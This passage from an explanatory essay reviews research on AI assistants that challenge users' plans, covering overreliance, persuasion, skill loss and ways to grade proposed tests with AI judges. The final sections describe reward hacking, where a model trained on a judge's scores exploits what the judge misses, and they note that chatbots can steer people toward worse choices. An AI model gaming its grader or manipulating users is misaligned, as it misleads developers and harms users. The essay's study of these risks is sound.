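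BlackSwan also objected more often in tasks that went wrong. When the assistant was about to finish a task, BlackSwan stopped it in 20.7 percent of the tasks that ended in failure and 2.9 percent of those that succeeded. An objection at that point therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with 1 for a critic who objects to everything. BlackSwan objected far more often earlier in the tasks, and over all its checks it rejected 54 percent of actions. An assistant can revise its own draft that often without bothering anyone, but a person would soon tire of so many objections. On three of the four models tested, the checking also cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as running the assistant without it.

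A more serious limit of the method for someone with a plan is that when the assistant can't settle a doubt by looking things up, it marks the doubt as deferred and goes ahead. This makes sense for a doubt such as whether the network will fail during a payment, since the only way to find out is to try. But if the cook asked an assistant to sign the lease, it would also defer the doubt that fewer than 120 households may subscribe, because no message or record would settle it, and it would sign. When an action is hard to undo, a deferred doubt should lead to a new test or a question to the user.

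### From benchmarks to the cook's leaflets

These studies most closely match cases where existing records can settle an assumption. Before asking the cook to do anything, an assistant with web access could take a few minutes to look up whether the council has refused extractors in the street, what rival services charge and how many households live within delivery range.

Demand is harder because the data don't exist yet. In 20 Questions, a model can list the animals and identify which ones lay eggs. An assistant could list reasons that households might not subscribe, but it might leave out competition from the supermarket's ready meals, and it can't tell how many deposits to expect in each case. Igoe and colleagues trained their system to simulate results using data from tens of thousands of real experiments, and an assistant is unlikely to have seen nearly as many leaflet campaigns for small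 kitchens. Li and colleagues' teaching program also needs a complete list of possibilities and the probability of each answer, so an assistant couldn't apply it directly to the cook's plan.

Each test would also take the cook time and money, while the benchmarks treat every question as equally expensive. Suppose the cook could rent a kitchen and sell subscriptions for two months, which would give the right answer 95 percent of the time but cost $9,000. A program that chose tests only by the information they provide would pick this trial, because it is expected to remove 0.71 bits of uncertainty and the leaflets only 0.28. But the trial is worth $17,500 before its cost and $8,500 after it, so the leaflets, which are worth $9,400 after their cost, are the better choice. Igoe and colleagues say costs are the next thing to add to their method.

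An assistant can still compare tests explicitly, which is the part that worked in both 20 Questions and biology. It could write down three or four tests, estimate how often each would pass with and without enough demand, and do the calculations in code, rather than just naming the test that seems best. It could also show the cook the estimates and try less favourable ones, since models tend to overestimate how much a single result will show. Nobody has tested whether this leads to better tests of people's plans, but it takes little effort to try and lets the cook correct a number that looks wrong.

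The cook then has to carry out the test, which none of these studies asked a user to do. The cook wants the kitchen and might choose the friendliest streets or count a promise as a deposit, while POPPER's execution agent has no stake in whether ZAP70 matters. The assistant can make such bias harder by giving specific instructions, such as choosing the streets from a map, telling the cook to leaflet every third house, and counting only money received by a fixed date.

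## Does questioning a plan reduce overreliance on the assistant?

A cook who follows the assistant's instructions for the leaflet test is still relying on the assistant, which chose both the assumption and the test. If it chose badly, the cook has to notice. An assistant that questions plans might make people more alert to its mistakes, or it might seem so thorough that they stop checking. Researchers have studied how questions and counterarguments affect people who use AI, but nobody in their experiments went out and tested a plan, so the results apply only to the assistant's questions and not to the leaflet test.

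### Making people stop and think

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid acting on a first impression. Software designers have borrowed the idea and call it a *cognitive forcing function*, a step in an interface that makes users think about a question before continuing. For example, users may have to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Designers tried this partly because having the AI explain its answers, a more obvious remedy, often failed. People can take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and accept a wrong answer more readily. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

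In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people disliked the forcing functions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) reported that the most effective steps were often the ones users found frustrating or complex.

Forcing people to think doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence (n = 373), in which three steps meant to make people think failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need a prompt most.

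### Questioning an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues, including Sarkar, who proposed "AI as provocateur", tested forcing functions on plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a reorganised set of council minutes and a news summary. For each task, participants saw a plan of four or six steps and a draft that followed it. The researchers had generated both in advance with GPT-4o and planted a fault in three of the plans. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

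Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. What they did next depended on their group.

- **Assumptions (45 people):** They picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed, either choosing from a list or typing their own answer.
- **What if (50 people):** They picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people):** They answered the assumptions question and then the "what if" question.
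- **None (60 people):** They clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, with the chance of a bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted accepting faulty work as overreliance and rejecting sound work as underreliance.

People who named assumptions overrelied least, and people who answered "what if" questions overrelied most. This was the only significant difference between groups, so neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that naming assumptions reduced overreliance, but the comparison shows only that it led to less overreliance than answering "what if" questions.

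Even that result is less certain than it looks. The published statistics imply that the researchers treated each person's three judgements about faulty work as if they came from three different people. A careful person who spots one fault will probably spot others, so three judgements from one person provide less independent evidence than the test assumes.

The researchers also fitted a mixed-effects model of accuracy, meaning whether people correctly recognised both faulty and sound work. The model accounts for repeated judgements by the same person. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw data but the least accurate in the model, where its odds of a correct judgement were less than half those of people who got no question (odds ratio 0.45).

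| Question | Rank for accuracy in the raw data | Accuracy according to the model | Accuracy if the model's coding is reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The most likely explanation is that the model predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. Its ranking of the groups is exactly the reverse of the ranking in the raw data. It also implies that people judged faulty work more accurately than sound work, whereas the raw data show the opposite. The researchers interpret the low figure for the assumptions group as a sign that it made fewer mistakes, but they don't mention a coding error.

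If the coding is reversed, naming assumptions roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgement compared with asking no question. But the paper gives a p-value of 0.002 for that comparison, and 0.33 after correcting for multiple comparisons. These values are incompatible, because even a strict correction for six comparisons would raise 0.002 only to 0.012. Until the discrepancy is explained, it is uncertain whether naming assumptions was better than asking nothing.

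The paper's account of what users liked is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, people found "what if" more helpful than naming assumptions, but the difference in ratings wasn't significant. People rated the combination of the two as the most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred naming assumptions and four preferred "what if". One interviewee complained that "what if" had interrupted their thinking.

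Naming assumptions may have helped by sending people back to the source material. One interviewee had skimmed the draft about product reviews without knowing how to check it. When they had to name an assumption, they noticed that the AI seemed to have relied on information that wasn't in the reviews. But the comparison with the "what if" questions wasn't entirely fair, because those questions followed a template, while GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for each step of each plan. The assumptions group may have done better because it got more specific clues.

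The experiment differs from the cook's situation. The AI made the plans, which were for writing a document, so participants had no savings or hopes invested in them. They could look for faults by rereading a page, but the cook can't learn how many households will subscribe that way. Participants given the "what if" question also only had to imagine a failure. A premortem is similar, but it treats the failure as certain and usually concerns the planners' own plan, so the question's poor results here are only weak evidence against premortems.

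### Questioning the user's reasons

In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) came closer to questioning a person's own plan. Participants estimated house prices and gave their reasons. A model trained on house prices then checked those reasons for missing information, unreliable evidence and conflicts between reasons. It presented questions about these flaws, along with suggested corrections and relevant patterns from its data.

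This approach reduced overreliance compared with more standard kinds of AI support, but it took more mental effort and could also increase underreliance. People who had learned to question their reasons apparently also became more willing to reject the AI's advice when it was right. A cook who reacted this way might catch a bad test but might also dismiss a good one, such as the leaflets. Overreliance fell mostly among people who were more educated, knew more about housing or were very familiar with AI, so a first-time restaurant owner might benefit less than an experienced one.

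In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students proposed a new website for reporting potholes and other local problems. Some then reviewed their proposals alone, some followed written instructions for thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and some faced an AI agent that argued on those people's behalf. The agent wrote four objections, let the student mark which were useful, and then wrote four more.

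Both the agent and the written instructions led students to report reconsidering more and to make more improvements than reviewing alone did. Students also generated and discarded more ideas with the agent than with the instructions. The researchers counted these changes and asked students about their thinking, but these measures can't show whether the city would have got a better website. The instructions alone produced a good part of the effect, so a cook might get some of the same benefit from a printed list of questions.

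An AI does have one advantage over a person as a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a group's view to test it. It has no colleagues who might resent it for disagreeing. Han and Martelaro cite research showing that people struggle to argue convincingly for a view they don't hold, and that colleagues may dislike them for trying.

### Telling people or asking them

An assistant could tell the cook that demand is the weak point, or ask questions until the cook works it out. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a study by the research company Behavioural Insights Team, compared these approaches among 3,793 British and American adults. Some had no AI, some could click for advice, some had to consult an assistant that gave direct advice, and some had to consult one that only encouraged reflection.

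One question concerned sunk costs, which are money that people can't get back. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then been offered a better room for free. Without AI, people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel if they had paid $300 than if they had paid a $30 deposit. Direct advice cut the gap to 16 points, while encouraging reflection made no significant difference. The cook would face the same temptation to stick with the plan if they had already paid a deposit on the premises when the leaflets failed.

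In another question, participants imagined that they were taxi drivers choosing between a route that made 11 percent of drivers late and one that made 15 percent late. One bad trip on the better route raised the share choosing the worse route by 32 percentage points without AI, but by only 10 points with direct advice. Direct advice also did significantly better here than encouraging reflection.

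Direct advice isn't always good, though. When people chose between magazine subscriptions, the assistant sometimes spotted a decoy, an option the seller had included only to make another look attractive, and then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote. People who got this advice were more susceptible to the decoy than people without AI.

Many people also gave up. Among those without AI, 94 percent finished the survey attentively, compared with 70 percent of those who had to get direct advice and 65 percent of those who had to reflect. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI, so the groups were no longer fully comparable. The dropout also suggests that an assistant may lose users if it answers every request with questions.

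### An argument can make people worse off

An assistant that argues back can change people's minds whether it is right or wrong. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse one, the share choosing the better fund fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants heard that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

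*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that counterarguments can even reverse people's judgements on moral dilemmas, which have no correct answer. People were more likely to change their answers if they felt unsure or found the question hard. The leaflet test is most useful to an undecided cook, who may also be the easiest to talk out of a good plan or into a bad one. A change of mind after a conversation is therefore poor evidence that the cook understands demand any better.

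### Advice for 640 businesses in Kenya

These experiments mostly lasted minutes or hours, and few participants had much to lose. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial, begun in 2023, with people who had more at stake. Researchers gave about half of 640 Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 adviser that they could message on WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. The owners ran poultry farms, food stalls, internet cafés and other small businesses, with monthly profits mostly between $15 and $340.

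The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to hear more about one of them. Owners with the adviser received an average of about 24 suggestions each. The researchers then tracked revenue and profit for two months.

The researchers found no clear average effect. Among owners of below-median businesses, those with the adviser did about 8 percent worse than those with the guide. Among stronger businesses, those with the adviser did about 15 percent better, though that gain on its own could be due to chance. The evidence that the effect differed between weak and strong performers is firmer, and the researchers had planned to look for that difference. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent and says more cautiously that strong performers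 "may have benefited" by over 15 percent.

Weak and strong performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weak performers with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business. Strong performers more often described changes that suited their own situation, such as finding another power source for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. The researchers concluded that the strong performers were better at choosing among the suggestions. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that human coaches might help supply it.

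The explanation is plausible but less well supported than the result. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested instead that weak performers had asked for help with harder tasks. They replaced that explanation after further analysis of the same trial, and they describe the later analysis as exploratory too. The trial also used an old model. A current assistant might ask more about the business first and suggest fewer generic discounts, but an owner would still have to decide which suggestions to follow.

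### Could a cheap trial replace judgement?

If weak performers lost money because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, they might do better to try each suggestion on a small scale first. Suppose a food stall sells 100 meals a week for $2 each, and each meal costs $1.20 to make, so the stall makes a weekly profit of $80. The adviser suggests a 10 percent discount, which cuts the profit on each meal from 80 cents to 60. The owner would have to sell 134 meals a week to make as much as before, and could find out in a week or two whether that happens.

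The owner would still have to know what to measure. If the discount raised sales to 120 meals, the stall would look busier and the owner might call the discount a success, even though profit had fallen to $72. An assistant could help by calculating, before the discount begins, that the stall must sell 134 meals for the discount to pass the test.

Such trials are also hardest to run in small businesses. A stall that sells 100 meals a week can expect sales to vary by about ten from week to week by chance, so a rise of 34 would stand out. A stall that sells ten meals a week can expect them to vary by about three, which is nearly as much as the rise it needs. The owner might have to run the discount for months to learn anything, and by then the trial would no longer be cheap. The weakest performers in Kenya may have had the most to gain from testing but been the least able to do it.

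Testing also would not make weak performers as likely as strong ones to end up with a good suggestion. Suppose that 4 of the 24 suggestions would help, and that 80 percent of good suggestions and 20 percent of bad ones pass a trial. A weak performer who picks at random has a 17 percent chance of picking a good one. If the chosen suggestion passes a trial, the chance that it is good rises to 44 percent. For a strong performer whose picks are good half the time, that chance rises to 80 percent.

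Both owners benefit, because each avoids adopting four out of five of the bad suggestions they try, but the strong performer stays well ahead. Trials could therefore prevent much of the harm from bad advice, though owners would still need judgement to choose what to try. This is only a calculation, and the Kenyan adviser suggested changes rather than trials of them, so we don't know whether weak performers would have run the trials or accepted the results.

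### When the assistant is gone

A cook who has run one good test might think of the next one without help. The evidence on whether people keep skills after using AI is mostly discouraging, but it comes from tasks very different from planning a business.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some of those people GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, and people who never had it solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak solvers with AI could pass that check by copying answers.

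In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took first, without AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71 percent compared with 77. People who had used AI also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they later did without it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, although the groups had similar scores at the start. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. How much people kept reasoning for themselves predicted their later performance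 better than how often they asked for help.

An AI that argues with people may not teach them to question their own judgments. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news items were real and then discuss them with an AI, which tried to correct any mistakes. The discussions raised accuracy by 21 percent, but after four weeks, people's accuracy on new items without the AI was 15.3 percent lower than at the start. The study had no comparison group without the AI, so some of the decline may have come from boredom or fatigue. According to MIT News, the researchers say the style of the conversation determines whether an AI builds people's skills or makes them dependent on it.

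BIT found no lasting benefit or harm. It then removed the AI and asked people a new question about sunk costs, whether to see a film with terrible reviews after buying a ticket. Those who had received advice about the hotel did no better or worse than anyone else.

Deliberate practice may work better. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI system called Vantage averaged 67.6 percent on a final business plan, compared with 60.5 percent for students who hadn't. The comparison included only 52 students, 16 of them without the AI, and the difference was barely statistically significant. A higher score on a written plan also doesn't mean the business would do better.

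How much this matters for the cook depends on how often they make such decisions. Someone who signs one lease in ten years mainly needs a good test now, and BIT's results suggest that direct advice may be the better way to provide it. A person who starts a new venture every year has more reason to practise, so the assistant could ask which belief they are least sure of and give its own view only after they answer.

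### Trusting the town or trusting the test

There are two plausible accounts of how a proposed test affects the cook's reliance on the assistant. In the first, the cook can judge demand by whether households pay deposits, instead of trusting what the assistant says about it. The five studies cited in *AI Watchdog* offer some support, since explanations helped when they made an answer easy to check, and a cheap test makes a claim about demand easier to check. A test also gives people something to do, and *It makes you think* identifies whether people could act on a critique as one of five aspects of how they experienced it.

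In the second account, the test is more AI output that the cook accepts without thinking. A numbered list of tests, each with a pass mark, looks rigorous even when the tests are poor. The Kenyan owners who cut their prices also received plausible suggestions with explanations and instructions, and many seem to have chosen badly.

A bad test can do more harm than no test. Suppose the cook thinks there is a 35 percent chance of enough demand, which is below the break-even point of 40 percent, so they should walk away. The assistant suggests asking the friend, who would almost always say yes whether or not there was enough demand. If the friend says yes and the cook gives that answer as much weight as a pass from the leaflet test, their estimate rises to 68 percent and they sign. But the answer should barely have moved their estimate from 35 percent, and signing loses about $4,500 on average.

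Both accounts could be true of the same cook. A good leaflet test could correct the cook's mistaken belief about demand, while the cook never asks whether the assistant should have checked the extractor first. The accounts' predictions differ most clearly when the assistant proposes a bad test, such as asking the friend. If testing makes people look for real evidence, they should often notice that the friend would say yes in any case. If they are only following instructions, they will ask the friend as readily as they would deliver leaflets. Ghosh and colleagues planted faults in plans, but nobody seems to have planted them in proposed tests.

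An assistant could add a small forcing function here. Before the cook runs a test, the assistant could ask how the test would turn out in a town where too few people wanted the meals, and show its own estimate only after the cook answers. This would take about a minute. A cook who realises that the friend would say yes in that town too has found the flaw in the test without having to trust the assistant.

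## How can the quality of a proposed test be measured?

The cook asks how the test would turn out in a town that didn't want the meals, which checks whether the result depends on the assumption being true. A developer comparing two assistants also has to check whether each proposed test addresses the right assumption, whether the user can run it, and whether the result would affect what the user does.

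### Four grades

A grader can score the choice of assumption by dividing the expected loss from the assumption the assistant named by the largest expected loss on the list. In the cook's ranking, the assumption about demand has the largest expected loss, $18,000, so naming it scores 100 percent. Naming the assumption that subscribers will stay, at $12,000, scores 67 percent, and naming the one about drivers scores 6 percent. This is fairer than giving credit only for the top answer, since a small change in one estimate could swap the top two.

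Youden's index measures how well a test separates true assumptions from false ones. It is how often the test passes if the assumption is true minus how often it passes if the assumption is false. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed it for diagnostic tests in 1950. A coin toss scores zero. For someone exactly undecided about a plan, the index also equals the test's value as a share of the value of perfect information. At a 40 percent chance of enough demand, perfect information would be worth $24,000 to the cook, so the leaflets, with an index of 60 percent, are worth $14,400.

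Developers can measure a test's feasibility by its cost as a share of what the plan puts at risk, and by the share of users who finish the test as described before they have to commit to the plan. They can learn the second number only by watching real users.

A test's effect on the decision is measured by the value of information minus the cost of the test. Another simple check, with real users, is to compare the share who go ahead with their plan after the test passes with the share who go ahead after it fails. If 90 percent go ahead either way, the test didn't change their decisions, however good it was.

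| What to grade | Measure | Leaflets asking for a deposit | Asking a friend |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Choice of assumption | Expected loss ÷ largest on the list | 100% | 100% |
| Separating true from false | Pass rate if true − pass rate if false | 60 points | 2 points |
| Feasibility | Cost ÷ amount at risk, and time | 1.5%, two weeks | 0%, one evening |
| Effect on the decision | Value of information − cost | $9,400 | $0 |

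Averaging these grades would be a mistake. Asking a friend gets full marks for its assumption and its cost, so it would get about half marks overall despite being worthless. The index and the effect on the decision also need separate rows because they can differ. For a cook who is already 80 percent confident, the leaflets still score 60 points on the index but have no value.

### Where the right answers come from

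The figures in that table are invented. To grade a real assistant, someone has to know which assumption was weakest and how often the test would have passed.

A panel of experts can grade almost any plan, but slowly. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), 25 machine-learning experts compared two AI-written research plans for each of 100 goals. Three experts compared each pair, at 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. A full evaluation of a business plan by one established method takes several trained evaluators several days, according to Katcharovski in *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*.

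Experts can also agree with each other and be wrong. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors predict which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The human rankings correlated with the amounts raised at between 0.04 and 0.45, and 0.04 is close to guessing. A panel is probably a better judge of whether one person can leaflet 500 households than of whether 120 of those households will subscribe.

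A researcher can instead plant a fault in a sound plan, as Ghosh and colleagues did with writing plans, and so know at least one right answer in advance. Making the plans in pairs helps. In one version of the cook's plan, nobody has paid yet, and in the other, 150 households have paid. A good assistant names demand for the first version and something else for the second. If the grader subtracts the rate at which an assistant names demand for the second version from the rate for the first, an assistant that always names demand scores zero.

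Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, and the "sound" plan may contain a worse fault that the researcher missed. An assistant that found this fault would lose marks for a correct answer. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar marking errors in a widely used benchmark of everyday planning tasks. Some of the benchmark's scheduling problems had several valid answers but gave a mark for only one, and its answers for trips counted a travel day as a day spent in both places.

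Past ventures have real faults and outcomes, but an owner can carry out a good plan badly, and someone who sees only the outcome might blame the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) shows how much execution can matter for AI agents. On a set of simulated household tasks, agents succeeded 48 percent of the time when they had a plan but could drift from it, and 92 percent of the time when a program held them to the plan's structure.

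Past outcomes also can't show what an untried test would have found. If a kitchen closed without delivering a leaflet, nobody knows how many deposits leaflets would have brought in. The biology benchmark EDB-Bio could hide experiments and reveal them later because scientists had already run them, but there is no such archive of leaflet tests.

### When the model already knows the ending

A language model's training data may include information about a past venture, a problem known as *contamination*. Kleinert et al. had models evaluate an archive of 171 new venture pitches and predict which ventures would survive, then compared the answers with the ventures' fundraising, their survival and evaluations by human investors. The models' answers matched the fundraising results well. Most of their apparent skill at predicting survival, however, came from prior exposure to some of the ventures'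 digital footprints.

A company that survives leaves behind reviews, news stories and job adverts, and a model trained on those pages may match the company to its pitch. If half the ventures in a set survive, a model that has memorised the outcomes of 30 percent and guesses the rest at random will get 65 percent right on average, with no foresight.

When a grader uses old plans to mark an assistant's choice of assumption, the assistant's training data may include how those plans turned out. If a kitchen closed for lack of subscribers and the local paper wrote about it, an assistant trained on the article will name demand and look perceptive. Removing the names may not be enough, because an unusual product can identify a business. A grader can ask the model to name the company behind each plan, and score separately the plans it identifies correctly.

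A safer remedy is to use ventures whose outcomes don't exist yet. Csaszar and colleagues chose projects that launched after the models' training data ended and collected the predictions while fundraising was still going on, so the models couldn't have remembered the answers. Each model compared every project with every other in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a correlation of 0.74 with the final amounts raised and put about 79 percent of pairs in the right order. With only 30 projects, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9.

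That result is encouraging for tests like the cook's, because Kickstarter backers also pay for something that doesn't exist yet. But it concerns which ventures will raise money, not which assumption is most likely to make one fail. Outcomes also take longer to observe for a kitchen. A Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, but a kitchen might take a year or more to fail, and by then the developer would have replaced the assistant.

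### Simulated worlds

A program can calculate the value of every test in a simulated world, where the designer sets how likely each assumption is to be true, how often each test passes in each case, and what everything costs. The program then scores the assistant's choice as a percentage of the best test's value. In the cook's world, the best test is the leaflets asking for a deposit, worth $9,400 after costs. An assistant that proposed the two-month trial in a rented kitchen, worth $8,500, would score 90 percent. Leaflets asking for a year's payment would score 47 percent, and asking a friend would score zero.

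The weakness of a simulation is that its designer made up the numbers. Csaszar and colleagues point out that business simulations test performance against known payoffs, not foresight about really uncertain outcomes. No supermarket will launch cheap ready meals in the simulated town unless the designer thought of it, and a good assistant should find unlisted threats like that.

Simulated users may also be an unreliable guide to whether a test is feasible. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) uses language models to play customers of businesses. Each simulated customer has to make all of the original customer's requests, add no new ones, and not invent answers it doesn't know. A simulated cook would need similar rules, and might still agree to deliver 500 leaflets that a real cook would not deliver. So a developer might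 use planted pairs to grade the choice of assumption and simulated worlds to grade the value of the test, but would need real users to grade feasibility.

### A scale borrowed from founder training

Researchers who train founders have had to solve a similar grading problem. In the London trial, research assistants scored interviews with founders on sixteen items, each from 1 to 5, or 0 when the founder had nothing to score. *The Theory-Based View and Strategic Pivots*, by Valentine, Novelli and Agarwal, gives the items in full.

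| Part | What the four items grade |
|---|---|
| Theory | Is it clear? Is it detailed? Does it consider alternatives? Does it rest on evidence? |
| Hypotheses | Do they state what the business depends on? Do they fit the theory? Do they specify what to learn and how to measure it? Could a test settle them? |
| Tests | Do they fit the hypotheses? Is the setting like the real business? Is the sample representative? Is the procedure the right one? |
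| Evaluation | Does it use data? Do the measures fit the aim? Is it systematic? Does it explain what the findings mean for the business? |

The training raised the average score by 0.39 points. Valentine and colleagues also built an automatic version of the score. They asked ChatGPT for lists of words typical of each part, such as "because" and "therefore" for theory, and measured how closely the interview transcripts matched the lists. The training raised the automatic score too, but founders could raise it just by talking more like scientists.

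About six of the sixteen items would apply to a test that an assistant has only proposed, including all four about tests. Most of the others are about how a founder explains the business or handles results, which don't exist until the test is run. Graders would also need concrete examples for each score. For representativeness, asking friends and relatives might score a 1, stopping people at a market stall a 3, and visiting every third house on streets chosen from a map a 5.

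The scale has no item for cost or for what the user will do after each result, so an adapted version should add both. A test could also score well despite asking an uninformative question. Suppose the cook asks every third household whether they would like good home cooking. The setting is right and the sample is representative, and although a grader might catch the problem under the item about procedure, they would have to think of it themselves. It would be better to ask graders directly how often the test would pass if the assumption were false.

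### Can AI do the grading?

Scoring thousands of proposed tests by hand takes too long, so developers often use an *AI judge*, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI judges are useful for comparing average scores but unreliable on single plans.

In Goel and colleagues' study, three leading models voted on which of two research plans was better. Their agreement with the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the models and the experts had each picked the first plan about half the time, they would have agreed on roughly 65 percent of the pairs. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI and expert judgments, using two sets of 60 business models. Single AI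 evaluations were often inconsistent or biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations from different models and prompts tended to resemble the experts' rankings.

LLM judges are unreliable partly because they are inconsistent. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same plans three times, the share it marked correct varied by up to 12 percentage points. But a judge can also be consistent and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's scores.

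AI judges can also give scores that are too high. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a paper on merchant risk assessments, five models' scores averaged 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. Compared with the other models, GPT-5.1 seemed to score its own work harshly, but its scores nearly matched the experts'. A developer who compared the judges only with one another might have rejected the one closest to the experts.

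AI judges can have other biases. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a study of 2,245 profiles in which AI evaluators systematically favoured applications written by a model from their own family, whatever the quality, so an assistant's developer should probably use a judge from another company. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends showing a judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, and sending the pair to a person if the judge's preference changes. Better models may still need such precautions. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges were susceptible to several, though its examples include models as old as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

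### Checking the judge

A developer can check a judge the way the cook checks a test, by comparing how often it raises an alarm when there is a fault with how often it does so when there isn't. Luo and Gao call the difference the *net detection rate*, which is the same as Youden's index. They applied it at Meta to a panel of AI judges that graded conversations between businesses' AI agents and customers. The panel had been in use for over a year, and every measure of its separate parts looked acceptable. At the first full audit, its net detection rate for failures that were the agent's fault was −0.022, which is no better than chance. After several rounds of audits and corrections, it reached 0.55.

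Luo and Gao's procedure would suit proposed tests. A person and the judge grade each item separately, and the person doesn't see the judge's answer. When the two disagree, a more skilled reviewer reads both answers and the judge's reasons, then decides. Senior annotators audit a sample of those decisions. Luo and Gao want a new audit whenever the product, the instructions or the underlying model changes.

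Suppose a developer collects 100 good tests and 100 bad ones, including some as weak as asking a friend whether the plan is good. If the judge flags 75 of the bad tests and 25 of the good ones, its net detection rate (the share of bad tests flagged minus the share of good tests flagged) is 0.5, plus or minus about 0.12. A sample of this size is enough to show that the judge does better than chance, but too small to show which of two decent judges is better.

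Human graders also make mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that they are an unreliable gold standard, partly because they defer to authority and overlook misinformation. In the final audit at Meta, the human comparison scored only 0.611 on the same failures. Planted bad tests are useful here because they are already known to be bad, so nobody has to judge them.

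### Scoring well with bad tests

Developers often train models on a judge's scores, and the models tend to exploit whatever the judge overlooks. Goel and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to write research plans, with a copy of the original model as the judge. That judge's scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps a stronger judge's scores no longer agreed with them. The later plans also contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the weaker judge's scores. The researchers used the version from step 100. Experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70 percent of comparisons, but rated them more feasible in only 36 percent. An assistant trained this way might propose tests that are thorough but too impractical for users to run.

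If a developer rewards an assistant for exposing weak plans, it could learn to propose tests that nearly always fail. With a pass mark of 30 deposits, for example, even a town with enough demand would pass less than 1 percent of the time, so the cook would give up nearly every good plan along with the bad ones. Rewarding the assistant for pleasing users could have the opposite effect. A pass mark of three deposits would please almost every user, because even a town without enough demand would nearly always reach it. Both tests score close to zero on Youden's index, as long as the grader includes both good and bad plans. Huang and colleagues similarly included claims they knew were false, which they created by shuffling POPPER's data.

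The index doesn't penalize a test for checking a trivial assumption. For example, the cook can find out whether the premises have electricity by flicking a switch, which is free and always gives the right answer, so that test does badly only on the choice of assumption. The grader should count only the first assumption an assistant names, because otherwise the assistant could list fifteen to ensure that one matches the reference answer.

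A test's value is the easiest grade to inflate, because the assistant may supply the estimates used to calculate it. For example, the test will look more valuable if the assistant assumes the user is undecided. The grader should get the starting estimate from the user before the assistant proposes a test.

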